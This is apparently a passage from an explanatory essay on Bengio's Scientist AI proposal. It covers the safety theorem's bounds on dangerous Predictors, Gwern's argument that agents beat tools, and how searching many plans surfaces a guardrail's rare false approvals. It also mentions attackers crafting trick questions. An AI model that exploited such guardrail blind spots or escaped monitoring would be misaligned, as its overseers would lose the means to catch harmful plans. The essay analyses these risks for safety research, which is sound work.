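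Networks with random settings can be grouped by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of them. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is at most *C* × *R*, so the share across all the groups is also at most *C* × *R*. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

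They expect *R* to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each of these errors occurred in 1 per cent of Predictors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They give this number only for a sense of scale. A real network's errors are often related. A network that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason, and the share making every error would then be close to the share making that single mistake.

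In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio supported the argument by saying that not much evil could come from a network with random settings. This is true of nearly all such networks, because they can't do anything. But the ones that matter are the extremely rare networks, also covered by *R*, that happen to predict about as well as a trained network.

The argument that *C* is small rests on consequence-invariance. If training gets no information about the effects of answers, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors would show that *R* is large, but failing to find them wouldn't show that it is small.

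The safety argument also depends on neutral data and starting assumptions, and on a guardrail that would be good enough if the Predictor were perfect. Danger here is judged by what the records make it reasonable to expect. If nothing in the records suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, advice to use it doesn't count as dangerous, even if the chemical kills people.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

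- People might deliberately use honest answers to do harm.
- The Predictor might make honest mistakes because it had too little data or computing power.
- Attackers might write questions designed to trick it.
- Engineers might use the Predictor as part of an agent, or let several Predictors interact.

Misuse is a particular problem for a system that gives everyone the same answer. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which two players each search one of two places for treasure, and share it if they choose the same place. If neither knows where it is, each gets half on average. If an AI tells only one player, the defender, where the treasure is, her average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both players, her share falls back to half. The AI is honest in both cases, but its honesty doesn't help the defender unless it can identify whom it is talking to.

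### Would an agent learn faster?

The dispute over whether an AI needs to act is older than Scientist AI. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools because they learn better and are worth more.

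Gwern argues that learning is more efficient when the learner can make choices. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after treating a fraction of the planned patients. A network can also learn more efficiently if it chooses which examples to train on and how long to spend on each. Gwern adds that an agent can always just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

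Scientist AI makes no such choices on its own. Given only the records of exercise and mood, a Predictor that assigned both causal models equal probability would average their answers. If a doctor raised people's exercise score to 2, the Predictor would put their average mood at 0.8, when the true figure would be either 1.6 or 0, depending on which model is correct. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the system has no drive to look for an experiment that would show which one is.

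Bengio and colleagues reply that people or explicit code can choose the experiments. The Predictor could estimate the outcome of each listed experiment under each theory, and the code could then pick the experiment likely to be most informative. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives an experiment a 90 per cent chance of success while the other gives it 10 per cent. On average, the result provides 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If the theories gave 60 and 40 per cent, it would provide only 0.03 bits. A short program can make this comparison without the Predictor needing any goals.

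This reply works well against many of Gwern's own examples. Stopping a trial early and finding a melting point by halving the range both follow written rules. These examples show that somebody or something should choose the data, but not that the learner itself must have goals.

The reply is weaker when nobody has a list of experiments. In open-ended research, thinking of the right experiment is often the hard part, and a short program can't do it. The Explainer might suggest experiments, but engineers would normally train it to do this by rewarding suggestions that turned out well, so the consequences of its suggestions would again shape its training. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned program choose which tools to use only if its success was judged by better predictions rather than by some effect on the world. They also admit that their safety argument wouldn't cover a Predictor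 trained on feedback from its own actions. The strongest language models of late 2026 learned partly from such feedback, by writing programs that were then tested, and nobody has shown that a Predictor could match them without it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that once code chooses the experiments and a laboratory carries them out, the whole system is an agent. The most informative experiment on a virus might be to make it more contagious, so the code that chooses experiments would need a guardrail too.

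### Would an agent be worth more?

Gwern's economic argument depends on what share of the time people take up. If a person takes up half the time of every trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A competitor that removes the person can go far faster. But in the laboratory where GPT-5 designed protein mixtures, each reaction took about 20 hours. If a person needed an hour to check each batch, removing them would speed up the work by only about 5 per cent. So the argument is strong for trading and writing software, but much weaker for a lot of biology.

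People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human partners left most of the play to the computer but still added a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

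Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies already build agents because customers want them. They add that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI shouldn't cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size, but that using it to monitor another company's agent would roughly double the computing bill. At the time, he was still planning a first rough version. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

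Turning a Predictor into an agent is easy. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone connects it to code that plays the highest-rated move. V-JEPA 2 controlled its robot arm in much the same way, by predicting the results of 800 possible movements and choosing among them. With Scientist AI, the code would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, then carry out the most likely one.

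Bengio now wants to build such an agent himself, because the world is demanding agents. He believes that similar mathematics can make it safe, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it. One difficulty is that a search through many plans tends to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, a search through ten million harmful plans will turn up about ten that it approves. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and rejecting any plan whose risk the network can't estimate with confidence. That should help when the network is uncertain about a plan's risk, but not when it is confidently wrong.
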